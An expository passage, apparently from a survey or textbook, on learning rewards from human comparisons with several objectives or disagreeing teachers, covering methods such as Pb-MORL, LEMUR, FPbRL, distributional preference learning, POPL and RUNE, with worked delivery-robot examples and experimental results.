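A method that learns many policies needs a score for the whole set. The most common score is hypervolume. The researcher picks a reference point that is worse than every policy on every objective, and draws a box between this point and each policy's returns. The hypervolume is the size of the region the boxes cover together.

For the robot, with zero speed and zero economy as the reference point, B's box has an area of 7 × 7 = 49. A and C each add 3, which gives 55, and D adds another 2. Without B and D, A and C would cover only 19. A set that dominates another always has a larger hypervolume. But the hypervolume depends on the units and the reference point, so it can't be compared between tasks. D also increases it, even though no user with a weighted sum would choose D.

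Mu and colleagues used hypervolume along with expected utility, which is the average weighted return over randomly chosen weights. They compared Pb-MORL with an "oracle", the same learning algorithm trained on the true rewards, in five tasks:

| Task | Objectives | Pb-MORL compared with the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | Treasure, time | About equal in expected utility |
| Fruit Tree | Six nutrients | Equal in expected utility, higher hypervolume |
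| Resource Gathering | Survival, gold, gems | Close to the best expected utility, lower hypervolume |
| Energy storage | Electricity cost, battery life | Higher expected utility, equal hypervolume |
| Highway driving | Speed, lane, collisions | Higher on both |

Pb-MORL sometimes did better than the oracle, which is surprising because the script computed every label from the rewards that the oracle used directly. Mu and colleagues suggest that comparisons emphasise relative benefits and so discourage the agent from pursuing speed. A simpler explanation is that the oracle trained badly. On the highway, its performance rose, collapsed and slowly recovered. The learned rewards may have been easier to train on, but the labels can't have contained information that the true rewards lacked. The experiments show that the method works when the teacher can calculate the labels from the true rewards,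 but they don't compare it with any other way of learning from comparisons.

### A separate reward model for each teacher

Adikari and colleagues start from a company that has several teachers with different priorities. In their method, LEMUR, an objective is the satisfaction of one teacher. Suppose a dispatcher puts a weight of 0.8 on speed and a fleet manager puts 0.3 on it. The robot's policies are then worth the following to each of them:

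| Policy | Dispatcher | Fleet manager |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8.2 | 3.7 |
| B | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| C | 2.8 | 7.3 |
| D | 7.0 | 4.5 |

LEMUR tries to learn these two columns and then find policies that trade one against the other. It works as follows:

1. **Pre-training.** The agent first explores without any task reward, seeking out unfamiliar states (a later section covers exploration). This fills a store of varied behaviour, from which the program takes all its questions.
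2. **Questions.** The program picks pairs of segments at random and asks each teacher about them. Every question also states a weighting, drawn at random from around the teacher's own. For a teacher with a weight of 0.6 on speed, it usually lies between about 0.42 and 0.77.
3. **Reward models.** Each teacher has a separate neural network, with one output for each component of the environment's hidden reward. The program fits it with the same formula as Pb-MORL, using only that teacher's labels. Weighting the outputs by the teacher's own weights gives a single predicted reward for that teacher.
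4. **Relabelling.** The program goes through its stored experience and replaces the old predicted rewards with new ones. Otherwise the agent would learn from scores that the reward models no longer support.
5. **Policies.** Six policies train at once on the shared store of experience. Each has its own weights on the teachers, such as 0.6 on the dispatcher and 0.4 on the manager.
6. **Policy weights.** A search procedure called Pareto simulated annealing shifts these weights during training, to spread the policies along the front. The program then goes back to step 2.

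Varying the weighting in step 2 serves the same purpose as in Pb-MORL. If every question used the teacher's weights, the labels would constrain only one combination of the network's outputs. With small variations in the weights, the labels constrain the outputs separately, at least for weightings near the teacher's.

This step still depends on the question that people can't easily answer, but LEMUR can work without it. Adikari and colleagues also tried ordinary reward models that predict a single number and don't take the weights as input. On a simulated running robot, the policies still improved steadily for both teachers, but the results were somewhat worse and varied more between runs.

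Another weakness is that the questions only cover behaviour from pre-training, so later rounds add labels without showing the teachers what the current policies do. If a policy finds a new way to earn predicted reward, the teachers have no chance to mark it as bad.

### How well did LEMUR do?

The main experiments used four simulated control tasks and two scripted teachers, with five runs per task, each using a different random seed. The table gives the hypervolume and its standard deviation. Pb-MORL also trained six policies in these experiments, and Adikari and colleagues adapted it to accept labels from two teachers.

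| Task | Where the teachers differ | LEMUR | Pb-MORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MO-LunarLander | Which engine's fuel to save | 11,000 ± 300 | 10,900 ± 600 |
| MO-Hopper | Speed or jump height | 3.67 ± 0.28 million | 2.27 ± 0.03 million |
| MO-Cheetah | Speed or low effort | 48.6 ± 1.3 million | 49.0 ± 1.2 million |
| MO-MetaWorld | Closing a drawer or low effort | 2.40 ± 0.97 million | 3.03 ± 2.25 million |

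LEMUR was clearly better than Pb-MORL on MO-Hopper. On the other three tasks, their scores were within one standard deviation of each other, and Pb-MORL had the higher average on two. The accuracy of the reward models partly explains these results. On MO-Hopper, LEMUR's predicted rewards had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the true ones, compared with 0.51 for Pb-MORL. On MO-Cheetah, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.70.

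A method can also have a high hypervolume and still fail at the task. On the drawer task, a fairness-based method that learned only one policy averaged a hypervolume of 2.90 million, higher than LEMUR's, but it failed to close the drawer. LEMUR came closest to the success rate of an agent trained on the true rewards.

Further tests on MO-Cheetah varied the number of questions per teacher from 260 to 5,200, with 3,900 as the default. More questions led to better policies, but even 260 produced adequate ones. LEMUR still performed fairly well when up to 15 per cent of the labels were wrong, and it worked with three and four teachers. Longer clips helped more than choosing the questions cleverly. The shared store of experience was the most important part of the algorithm, while removing the relabelling caused only a modest drop in performance. Adapting the policy weights made no difference on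 this task.

The standard teachers on MO-Cheetah have similar preferences. One gives speed a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.4, so every policy that trades off between the teachers' preferences corresponds to a weight on speed between 0.4 and 0.6. The delivery robot would use B throughout that range. In a harder version, where the teachers give speed weights of 0.9 and 0.1, LEMUR still achieved more than 90 per cent of the return of an agent trained on the true rewards.

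### Is it a mistake to pool the labels?

A company could put all the labels into one dataset and fit a single reward model, as people usually do when training chatbots. This works badly for the dispatcher, who ranks the policies A, B, C, and the manager, who ranks them C, B, A. If both always choose the policy they prefer, every pair gets an equal number of votes on each side. The pooled model therefore scores all three the same, so the agent's reward doesn't favor B, even though B is only 0.3 points worse than C for the manager.

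In Adikari and colleagues' experiments, the pooled agent made no progress on any of the four tasks. They conclude that combining conflicting feedback into one number destroys the signal. A second agent, which kept a separate reward model for each teacher and trained on the average of their predictions, also failed. Its failure is harder to explain. For the delivery robot, the average is 5.95 for A, 7 for B and 5.05 for C, so the highest average goes to B, the sensible compromise. LEMUR's middle policies also learned successfully when trained on nearly the same average.

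Two other differences may explain some of the gap. The agents that failed trained alone, whereas LEMUR's six policies shared their experience, and LEMUR did much worse without this sharing. The scoring also favoured sets of policies, because it used the best recent return of any policy in the set for each teacher. LEMUR therefore had six chances with each teacher and could use different policies for different teachers.

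The pooled labels may not have conflicted. Each scripted answer depended only on the two segments and the weighting stated in the question, so both teachers would have given the same answer to the same question. A reward model that receives the weighting as input, as the pooled one apparently did, could fit all the labels. The experiments show that the pooled agent failed, but not that conflicting labels were the reason. The case for separate models is stronger with real people, who may have different ideas of what "considerate" means and can't attach a weighting to their answers.

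### What scripted teachers leave out

A scripted teacher applies explicit weights, adds up rewards exactly as the reward model assumes, and uses every part of a segment. Tests with such teachers can show whether a method recovers a reward function of the right form, but not whether people's judgements have that form. Flipping some labels at random doesn't solve this problem, because people's errors often have a pattern. For example, someone watching a two-second clip may notice speed much more than energy use.

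Adikari and colleagues ran one test with people, on MO-Cheetah. Two members of their team served as teachers, one instructed to prefer fast running and the other calm, low-effort movement. Each gave 200 labels in under 30 minutes, and could declare a tie or skip a pair they found incomparable. An agent trained only on the first teacher's labels ran in long bounds, while one trained only on the second's moved in a low crouch and covered less ground. LEMUR produced a policy that balanced the two styles.

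This shows that the method can run on human labels. The researchers describe it as a test of feasibility, since the teachers knew both the task and the method. The researchers judged the result by looking at the movements and didn't measure whether either teacher preferred it to the alternatives. Each teacher also had only one simple aim, so neither had to weigh several objectives.

### Who chooses among the policies?

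LEMUR learns from feedback what each teacher wants, but not how much weight each teacher should get. The search procedure sets the six policies' weights only to spread them out. The dispatcher would pick policy A and the manager policy C, so a company with one robot still has to choose. Policy B scores 1.2 points lower than A for the dispatcher and 0.3 points lower than C for the manager. Calling B a fair compromise assumes that a point means the same to both.

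Siddique, Sinha and Cao (2023), in *Fairness in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, settle the question in advance with a welfare function. Their method, FPbRL, sorts a policy's returns from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight:

welfare = 1 × (lowest return) + ½ × (second lowest) + ¼ × (third lowest) + …

This is a generalised Gini welfare function. For the robot's speed and economy, B scores 7 + 3.5 = 10.5, D scores 7, and A and C score 6 each. The rule gives the larger weight to whichever objective is doing worse, so unlike a weighted sum, it has no fixed weight for speed. If B were unavailable and the robot couldn't randomise, it would choose D.

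The teacher gives one overall judgement per pair of segments, and the method assumes that the teacher prefers the segment with higher welfare. The reward model has one output per objective, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses the welfare of these outputs instead of their weighted sum. Training then adjusts the policy to increase welfare, so the objective that currently scores lowest has the most influence. The labels don't specify any objective, and swapping two outputs would leave every prediction unchanged.

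Siddique and colleagues tested FPbRL with synthetic preferences on three problems: protecting both sea otters and the abalone they eat, collecting three kinds of resources evenly, and controlling traffic lights for four roads. It achieved higher welfare and more even results than either ordinary preference learning or PPO, as one would expect, since only FPbRL was trained to maximise welfare. At the traffic lights, treating the roads more evenly slightly increased total waiting time, because roads with few cars got more priority.

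The method did much worse in Adikari and colleagues' comparison, where it made no progress on three of the four tasks. The welfare function probably wasn't the cause. On the continuous control tasks, FPbRL used its original PPO training, and LEMUR also learned far more slowly with PPO. When LEMUR used its own training algorithm to maximise the same kind of welfare function on MO-Cheetah, it did about as well as with weighted sums.

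A later version, *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Sinha and Cao, 2026), tried synthetic teachers that were short-sighted, inconsistent or noisy. The policies remained efficient and balanced. These teachers are more realistic, but they still simulate people who judge by welfare.

A welfare function also needs the objectives to share a scale, as waiting times on four roads do but speed and economy don't. If the colleague records economy in units ten times larger, A's welfare becomes 5.1 and B's 4.2, so the "fair" choice is A, the policy that drains the battery. The designer still decides how quickly the weights fall. With weights of 1 and 0.9, the rule is close to a plain sum, while with 1 and 0.01 it depends almost entirely on the worst-off objective.

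## What can comparisons reveal when the person's weighting is hidden?

Pb-MORL and LEMUR can separate the objectives because each of their questions includes a weighting. Ordinary comparisons don't include one, and what they reveal depends on whether they were all made using the same hidden weights.

### One person with fixed weights

Suppose the operator always gives speed a weight of 0.6, and we have no measurements of either objective. The table shows two explanations of the operator's answers.

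| Policy | Speed and economy, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Speed and economy, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weighted sum in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 1 | 12 and 0.8 | 6.4 |
| B | 7 and 7 | 8.4 and 5.6 | 7.0 |
| C | 1 and 10 | 1.2 and 8 | 4.6 |
| D | 8 and 3 | 9.6 and 2.4 | 6.0 |

The weighted sums are the same, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives each label the same probability under both explanations. No amount of data can distinguish them, so the weights stay unknown.

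The labels don't determine the objectives either, or even how many there are. They fit a third explanation, in which the operator has only one objective, equal to the weighted sum. Only B would then be on the Pareto front, whereas all four policies are on it under the other two explanations, so the labels don't reveal the front.

None of this matters to an operator whose weights stay fixed, because an ordinary reward model learns the weighted sum, which is enough to find B. If the weights change, the model needs new labels.

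We can recover even the weighted sum only if we know how the person turns values into answers. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of an answer as the gap in reward, multiplied by the person's attention, plus a default that reflects habit. This operator chooses B over A 65 per cent of the time, which is a log-odds of about 0.6. That fits a reward gap of 0.6 with full attention, a gap of 1.2 with half attention, or no gap and a habitual lean towards B. The paper proves that for any rewards, some set of defaults explains the data perfectly, so a larger model or more labels of the same kind won't help recover the true rewards.

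Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, seem to reach a more hopeful conclusion. They set out to infer several hidden reward functions from a person who applies hidden weights, and state that the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of objectives and to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. But their proofs and their algorithm fit weights to the differences in return on each objective, and treat those differences as known. They have therefore solved the easier problem of inferring weights over known objectives. (Their written argument also yields only 1/ε⁴, although standard results for this type of regression do give 1/ε².)

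They also want to recover a range of weights by fitting several weight vectors to different subsets of the answers. They don't explain how to sort the answers by the weights that produced them, which is the main difficulty when people differ. The paper has no experiments.

### Pooled answers from people who disagree

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model, such as who answered, which criterion they had in mind, or what day it was. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot to advise school students on college admissions. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which helps most users slightly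 and harms the poorer ones badly.

They prove that a single reward model trained on such data learns to rank the options by Borda count, a well-known voting rule, given unlimited labels and pairs drawn uniformly at random. An option's Borda score is its average probability of winning against the other options.

Suppose the delivery company has 100 customers, of whom 60 put a weight of 0.9 on speed and 40 put a weight of 0.1 on it. Each customer always picks the policy that is worth more to them.

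| Policy | Worth to the 60 | Worth to the 40 | Average worth | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.1 | 1.9 | 6.2 | 0.60 |
| B | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0.47 |
| C | 1.9 | 9.1 | 4.8 | 0.40 |
| D | 7.5 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 0.53 |

The pooled model gives A the highest reward, although B is worth more on average and 40 customers get very little from A. It even ranks B below D.

A label shows which option a person prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that each person contributes an option's percentile in their own ranking, so intense preferences count for little more than mild ones. They note that this can also be a safeguard, because averaging people's values would let a small group with extreme preferences decide the outcome.

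Labels like these can't reveal the average worth of an option. If the 40 customers cared only a tenth as much about every difference, they would give the same answers, but A would have the highest average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that every deterministic learning algorithm gets the ranking by average worth wrong for some population, even with unlimited comparisons. The two rankings agree if hidden context only adds independent noise from the same distribution to each option.

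A voting rule also gives voters a reason to lie. The 40 customers can't make C win, but they can pretend that D is their favourite. D's Borda score then rises to 0.80, and they get a policy worth 3.5 to them instead of 1.9.

The result also depends on which policies are in the pool. If the company adds two slightly worse copies of B, B beats both of them every time and its score rises to 0.68, while A's stays at 0.60. The robot would then switch from A to B, even though nobody wants either copy.

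The Borda result also assumes that people compare every pair equally often. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, drop this assumption and show that each pair counts towards the fit in proportion to how often it appears in the data. These frequencies make no difference if the answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, but these customers' answers don't. Suppose the company compares only A with C, B with C, and B with D. Policies A and B each beat C 60 per cent of the time, and D beats B 60 per cent of the time. A 60 per cent win rate corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41, so the fit places A and B 0.41 above C, and D 0.41 above B. D now has the highest reward, although 60 of the 100 customers prefer A to D.

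### Learning a range of values for each option

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is distributional preference learning. The reward model predicts a range of values for each option instead of one number. In one version, it predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that option a beats option b is

Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns a probability to each of several fixed values. A wide range suggests that hidden context affects how people judge the option, and no amount of data will narrow it.

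They tested this on a public dataset in which raters judged some pairs of chatbot answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The reward model's input did not include the criterion. In the version with means and standard deviations, the text of the answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in value when the model was trained on helpfulness labels alone, 77 per cent with harmlessness labels alone, and 53 per cent with both. This drop makes it possible to detect hidden context even when nobody has recorded it.

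The next test used "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. It measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The cautious versions score an answer by the bottom 1 per cent of its predicted range.

| Reward model, trained on both kinds of label | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
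| Mean and standard deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed values | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed values, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from avoiding answers that score badly on one of the two criteria. Models that predicted a range without this caution did worse than the ordinary model. Training on harmlessness labels alone reduced the rate to 3.7 per cent, but that model judged helpfulness no better than chance.

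### Which tastes go together?

A range of values for each option doesn't show whether the same people give the low values each time. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) object in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* that this can hide unfairness in tasks with several steps. Suppose half the customers value streets X and Y at 1 and street Z at 0, and the other half value X and Y at 0 and Z at 1. Each street then has the same range of values. But a route along X and Y is worth 2 to the first half and 0 to the second, while a route along Y and Z is worth 1 to everybody. A model with a separate range for each street can't distinguish these routes.

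Pairwise comparisons don't contain the missing information. If people break ties at random, each street wins half its comparisons, just as it would if tastes for the three streets were unrelated. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that infinitely many patterns of correlation produce the same pairwise probabilities in a standard model where people's values follow a joint normal distribution.

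Asking customers to pick the best of three streets reveals the pattern. These customers would pick Z half the time and X and Y a quarter of the time each. If their tastes for the three streets were unrelated, they would pick each a third of the time. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that, in their model, best-of-three choices determine the average values and the correlations, apart from the zero point and the scale.

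Recording who gave each answer also helps. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) fits a set of reward functions that all users share and gives each user a weight on each function. It splits each weight into a part common to the population and a personal deviation. Weights can be negative, so one user can dislike what another likes.

This can recover each person's overall reward, but the shared functions need not be the objectives. In the LEMUR example, we can write the dispatcher's and the fleet manager's rewards as mixtures of speed and economy. We can also use their two rewards as the shared functions, and the labels fit both choices equally well.

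### A reward function for each unknown group

Often nobody has recorded who answered. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues' method, Pareto Optimal Preference Learning (POPL), then treats every comparison as an objective that a reward function can pass or fail:

1. The program creates a random set of candidate reward functions.
2. It puts the comparisons in a random order and works through them, discarding candidates that rank the pair wrongly. If every remaining candidate fails, it keeps them all and moves on.
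3. It copies the survivor into a new set, and repeats step 2 with new random orders until the set is full.
4. It makes small random changes to the new set and goes back to step 2.

When two comparisons contradict each other, the method follows the one earlier in the order, so different orders favour different groups. The method can also work directly on policies. To serve a customer, the program uses a few of that customer's answers to choose from the final set.

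Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that, if nobody makes mistakes, each group's best policy is Pareto optimal with respect to the comparisons, but a policy can be Pareto optimal without being any group's best. Suppose one group ranks the policies A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A. The data then contain both possible answers for each of the three pairs. Any ranking agrees with exactly three of the six labels, so all six rankings are Pareto optimal, although the groups hold only two of them.

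The experiments were more encouraging than this example. In a grid world where scripted groups preferred different doors, POPL found a policy for each door, while a rival method that trained many policies found only one. On simulated robot arms, where one group preferred safe movements and the other preferred speed, POPL tended to find better policies for each group and better compromises. On the jailbreak test, it ranked the harmful answer higher 17.6 per cent of the time, or 15.0 per cent with a cautious score. That beats an ordinary reward model but not the best cautious model in the table.

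### Letting the teacher answer "incomparable"

Drago and colleagues return to a single teacher with several objectives, but let the teacher give one of four answers: the first trajectory is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable because each is better in some respect. They cite behavioural research in which people postponed decisions more often when the options conflicted, and chose more consistently when they were allowed to postpone.

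Let δ₁, …, δ_d be the first trajectory's lead on each of the d objectives, and let m be the average of these leads. The model gives each answer a score:

- First is better: (δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2
- Second is better: −(δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2
- Equally good: α
- Incomparable: γ × √((δ₁ − m)² + … + (δ_d − m)²) + β

The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. The square root measures how unevenly the leads are spread over the objectives, and γ is the teacher's sensitivity to such conflict. α and β measure how readily the teacher answers "equal" and "incomparable". The sum weights all objectives equally, so any weights the teacher has are already part of the objectives' units. With one objective and only the first two answers, the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

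A leads B by 3 on speed and trails by 6 on economy, so its leads add up to −3. With γ = 0.5, "A is better" scores −1.5 and "B is better" scores 1.5. The average lead is −1.5, and both leads are 4.5 away from it, so the square root of the summed squared differences is 6.36. With α = 0.5 and β = −1, "incomparable" scores 2.18. The table shows the resulting probabilities, along with those for two other pairs.

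| Pair | Leads (speed, economy) | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3, −6 | 1% | 29% | 11% | 58% |
| A and D | 2, −2 | 19% | 19% | 32% | 29% |
| B and a policy scoring 4 on both | 3, 3 | 91% | 0% | 7% | 2% |

### Why the model is hard to fit

Drago and colleagues require any such model to make "better" the most likely answer when one trajectory is far ahead on every objective, "equal" when there is no difference, and "incomparable" when each is far ahead on at least one objective. They prove that with two or more objectives, no model can both meet these requirements and have a convex loss for every answer. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so an algorithm that keeps going downhill reaches the lowest point.

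Suppose the teacher calls A and B incomparable. The label doesn't show which of them is faster. A model in which A is faster and B more economical fits well, and so does one in which B is faster and A more economical. A model halfway between these two, in which A and B don't differ, fits worse. The loss therefore has two minima with higher loss between them, and training may stop at one that is not the lowest.

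As a result, their bound on the model's error has an extra term that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and doesn't shrink with more data. For two objectives, they give a procedure that finds the lowest point by solving many convex problems, but they leave finding an efficient one for three objectives as an open question. In an earlier thesis, *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, Bianconi proposed three other models that make different trade-offs between meeting the requirements and being easy to fit.

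### What the four answers leave open

The scores depend on the leads only through their sum and their spread. With enough varied comparisons, the learner can work out the sum exactly. It can't work out the spread separately, only the product of the spread and γ, because doubling the spread and halving γ leaves every score unchanged. How much this leaves undetermined depends on the number of objectives.

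With two objectives, A's leads over B sum to −3 and differ by 9, so they must be 3 and −6. The learner can't determine which lead is for speed, but a person can usually see this from the behaviour. If γ is unknown, the leads could also be 7.5 and −10.5, with γ = 0.25. The conflict between the objectives is then twice as large, and the teacher is half as sensitive to it.

**Three or more objectives.** Suppose noise matters too, and the two policies are equally noisy, so the leads are 3, −6 and 0. Leads of −5, 4 and −2 have the same sum and spread, so they give the same probabilities, even though A is now slower and more economical than B. With three objectives, the combinations that give these probabilities form a circle, and the learner can rotate all its estimates around this circle without changing any prediction.

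Drago and colleagues illustrated this in a small grid world with a scripted teacher that followed their model. They used the true value of γ and 5,000 comparisons in each of ten runs. With two objectives, reaching a target cell and reaching the top row, the learned rewards closely resembled the true ones. When they added avoiding obstacles as a third objective, the learned rewards for the other two included part of the obstacle penalty.

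### Which policies can the designer trust?

The sum of the objectives is always correct, so the policy that maximises it is also correct. This holds for any number of objectives, but the same is true with an ordinary reward model. The additional answer is useful only if it helps find other policies on the Pareto front.

With two objectives, every weighting of the learned objectives corresponds to some weighting of the true ones. If the designer guesses γ correctly, weighting the learned objectives can produce every policy that some weighted sum of the true ones selects. If the guess is too high, the range of true weights shrinks towards the middle. With a guess twice the true γ, learned weights from 0 to 1 correspond to true weights from 0.25 to 0.75, which still finds A, B and C. With a guess four times too high, the range is 0.375 to 0.625, which finds only B. A guess that is too low is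 worse. At half the true γ, putting all the learned weight on speed corresponds to a true weight of 1.5 on speed and −0.5 on economy, which rewards the robot for wasting its battery. Drago and colleagues therefore recommend guessing high.

With three objectives, weightings close to equal still give Pareto-optimal policies, but others give only approximately Pareto-optimal ones. Another policy could be better on every objective by up to a quarter of the largest range of any objective. Beyond three objectives, Drago and colleagues call the guarantees vacuous, although the policies that are best for the sum or for nearly equal weights are still Pareto-optimal. They suspect that four possible answers can't carry enough information.

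Their model also becomes less sensible at that point, because its measure of conflict increases when a trajectory's leads differ in size, even if they all have the same sign. A trajectory that is far ahead on one objective and level on the rest is clearly better, but a large γ makes "incomparable" the most likely answer. A small γ prevents this, but "incomparable" must also be the most likely answer when the objectives truly conflict, and that requires a larger γ as objectives are added. With three objectives, values of γ between about 0.31 and 0.61 meet both conditions, but with four, no value does.

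A meter for one objective would remove most of the ambiguity. Suppose the robot records its speed in unknown units, and the learner doesn't know γ. A's learned leads over B in speed and economy sum to −3 and differ by 9c, where c is the unknown scale of the conflict, so the speed lead is (−3 + 9c)/2. A's leads over D sum to 0 and differ by 4c, so the speed lead is 2c. If the measured speed lead over B is one and a half times the lead over D, c must be 1, and subtracting the speed leads from the sums gives the economy leads. With three objectives that are not mixtures of one another, a single meter leaves only the labels of the other two undetermined.

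## How much weight should exploration get?

People can only compare behaviour that the agent has produced. If the delivery robot has never taken the canal path, no clip shows it, and the reward model has to estimate its value from other behaviour. Many methods therefore give the agent a bonus for trying unfamiliar behaviour. This bonus is a second reward even if the operator has only one objective, so somebody must decide how much weight to give it.

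The operator doesn't want exploration for its own sake, so the weight on exploration should be zero by the time the robot is deployed. But nobody knows how large that weight should be at the start or how quickly it should fall.

### A bonus for disagreement

A bonus can come from the reward model itself, as Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, RUNE, trains an ensemble of three reward models on the same labels. The models start from different random values and train on different batches, so their predictions tend to differ most where labels are scarce. The agent's reward at training step t is

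(mean of the three predictions) + βₜ × (their standard deviation)

Suppose the models all give a familiar street a reward of 0.6 but give the canal path 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The path's mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is about 0.24, so the robot tries it only if βₜ is above 0.41. Clips of the path can then appear in the questions. If people like it, all three predictions rise and the robot keeps using it. If they don't, the predictions fall and the bonus disappears.

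RUNE's coefficient is much smaller than 0.41. It follows the schedule

βₜ = β₀(1 − ρ)ᵗ

with β₀ = 0.05. Liang and colleagues tried values of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001 for ρ, which halve the coefficient about every 700, 7,000 or 70,000 steps. All predictions lie between −1 and 1, so even the strongest disagreement adds only about 0.05 to the reward. In the example, the canal path would get a bonus of 0.012, which could only decide a near tie.

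The bonus also shrinks as new labels make the predictions more similar. But the coefficient depends only on the number of training steps, not on the number of labels. Liang and colleagues chose the schedule by hand.

Their paper uses one scripted teacher with one reward function, so it doesn't address several human objectives. A designer with separate ensembles for speed and considerateness would have two measures of disagreement and would have to decide how much weight to give each.

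### What the bonus achieved

The experiments used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and a scripted teacher that made no mistakes. Liang and colleagues added the bonus to PEBBLE, a standard preference-learning algorithm, and to PrefPPO, which is based on PPO. The table gives the average final success rate over five runs at two label budgets.

| Task | Labels | Without bonus | With bonus |
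|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 10,000 / 5,000 | 98% / 94% | 100% / 99% |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 / 5,000 | 80% / 80% | 100% / 90% |
| Door Unlock | 5,000 / 2,500 | 66% / 64% | 80% / 80% |
| Door Open | 4,000 / 2,000 | 100% / 90% | 100% / 100% |
| Door Close | 1,000 / 500 | 100% / 80% | 100% / 100% |
| Window Close | 1,000 / 500 | 94% / 86% | 100% / 99% |
| Button Press (PrefPPO) | 20,000 / 10,000 | 46% / 35% | 64% / 51% |

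On every task, the agent with the bonus did at least as well on the smaller budget as the agent without it did on the larger one. But some of the differences may come from a single run. On Door Close with 500 labels, the standard deviation without the bonus was 40 points, which is what you would get if four runs succeeded completely and one failed completely.

Liang and colleagues also compared RUNE with three bonuses that don't depend on the reward model:

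- **State entropy** rewards states that are far from those the agent has already visited.
- **Disagreement** rewards actions whose results an ensemble of models predicts differently.
- **ICM** rewards actions whose results a single model predicts badly.

All three bonuses helped PEBBLE learn faster, and RUNE's helped most. But every method used the same starting weight, β₀ = 0.05, and the same three decay rates, even though the bonuses have different units. RUNE's bonus has the same units as the reward, so doubling all the reward predictions would double both the reward and the bonus and leave the best policy unchanged. The other bonuses measure distances or prediction errors, so 0.05 may be a poor starting weight for them. The comparison may therefore favour RUNE.

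No reported ablation varies the coefficient. Liang and colleagues tested ensembles of three, five and seven models and found little difference. They also reduced the number of questions per session from 50 to 10 on one task, which hurt PEBBLE much more than RUNE. In a third test, the bonus brought the learned reward closer to the true one. They report only the best results from tuning the schedule, so a reader can't tell how much a bad choice of ρ would hurt performance.

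Tuning is cheap with a script but not with people. Trying three decay rates with 10,000 labels each would take 30,000 answers.

A later test with fewer labels was less favourable to RUNE. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared it with PEBBLE on six Meta-World tasks, using 250 or 1,000 labels per task. After a million steps, RUNE's average success rate was 60 per cent and PEBBLE's was 53. RUNE did much better on Window Open (60 per cent against 20) but much worse on Door Lock (54 against 82).

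Ni and colleagues plotted where the arm went on Door Lock and found that RUNE did not focus on the area around the lock. Their explanation is that reward models can disagree about behaviour unrelated to the task. Their own bonus is largest for positions that people favour but the arm has seldom visited. Combined with a new way of choosing clips, it raised PEBBLE's average to 86 per cent. However, the bonus's coefficient follows the same kind of schedule as RUNE's, with a hand-picked starting value of 0.1.

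Language models have a similar problem when people keep labelling new answers during training. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) describes several methods that put the bonus into the fitting of the reward model. They choose the reward function that maximises

−(loss on the labels) + α × (the highest expected reward any policy could earn under it)

The second term favours reward functions that overestimate the reward of uncertain answers, so the language model generates those answers and people judge them. If the unknown weight α is too large, the reward model stops fitting the labels.

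### Exploring before the first question

An agent can also explore in a separate phase, before anyone labels anything. LEMUR, which learns a reward model for each teacher, starts this way. The agent's only reward in this phase is the logarithm of the distance between its current state and the k-th nearest state it has visited.

Adikari and colleagues removed this phase in a test on the simulated running robot MO-Cheetah. The agent improved faster at first but ended with lower returns. They conclude that the varied early experience eventually leads to better reward models and policies. LEMUR probably depends on this phase more than most methods do, because it takes all its questions from the behaviour the phase produces.

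A separate exploration phase is also a schedule, in which exploration has all the weight until a chosen step and none afterwards. The designer chooses the length of the phase instead of a decay rate. The phase needs no labels, but without them it can't concentrate on behaviour that people might like. A decaying bonus can take labels into account, but the agent has to balance it against the task for as long as the bonus lasts.

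RUNE kept PEBBLE's exploration phase of 9,000 steps, so its experiments measure what a bonus adds to that phase, not whether the bonus or the phase is better. LEMUR's test measures the effect of such a phase without a later bonus.

Even learning without a task reward can involve a weight. In *Diversity is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) trained simulated robots to develop different skills. The program picks a skill at random for each episode, and a separate network learns to identify it from the states the robot visits. The robot's reward is higher when its skill is easier to identify. With 50 skills, the reward is log 50, or about 3.9, when the network gives the correct skill a probability of 1, and zero when it gives every skill the same probability.

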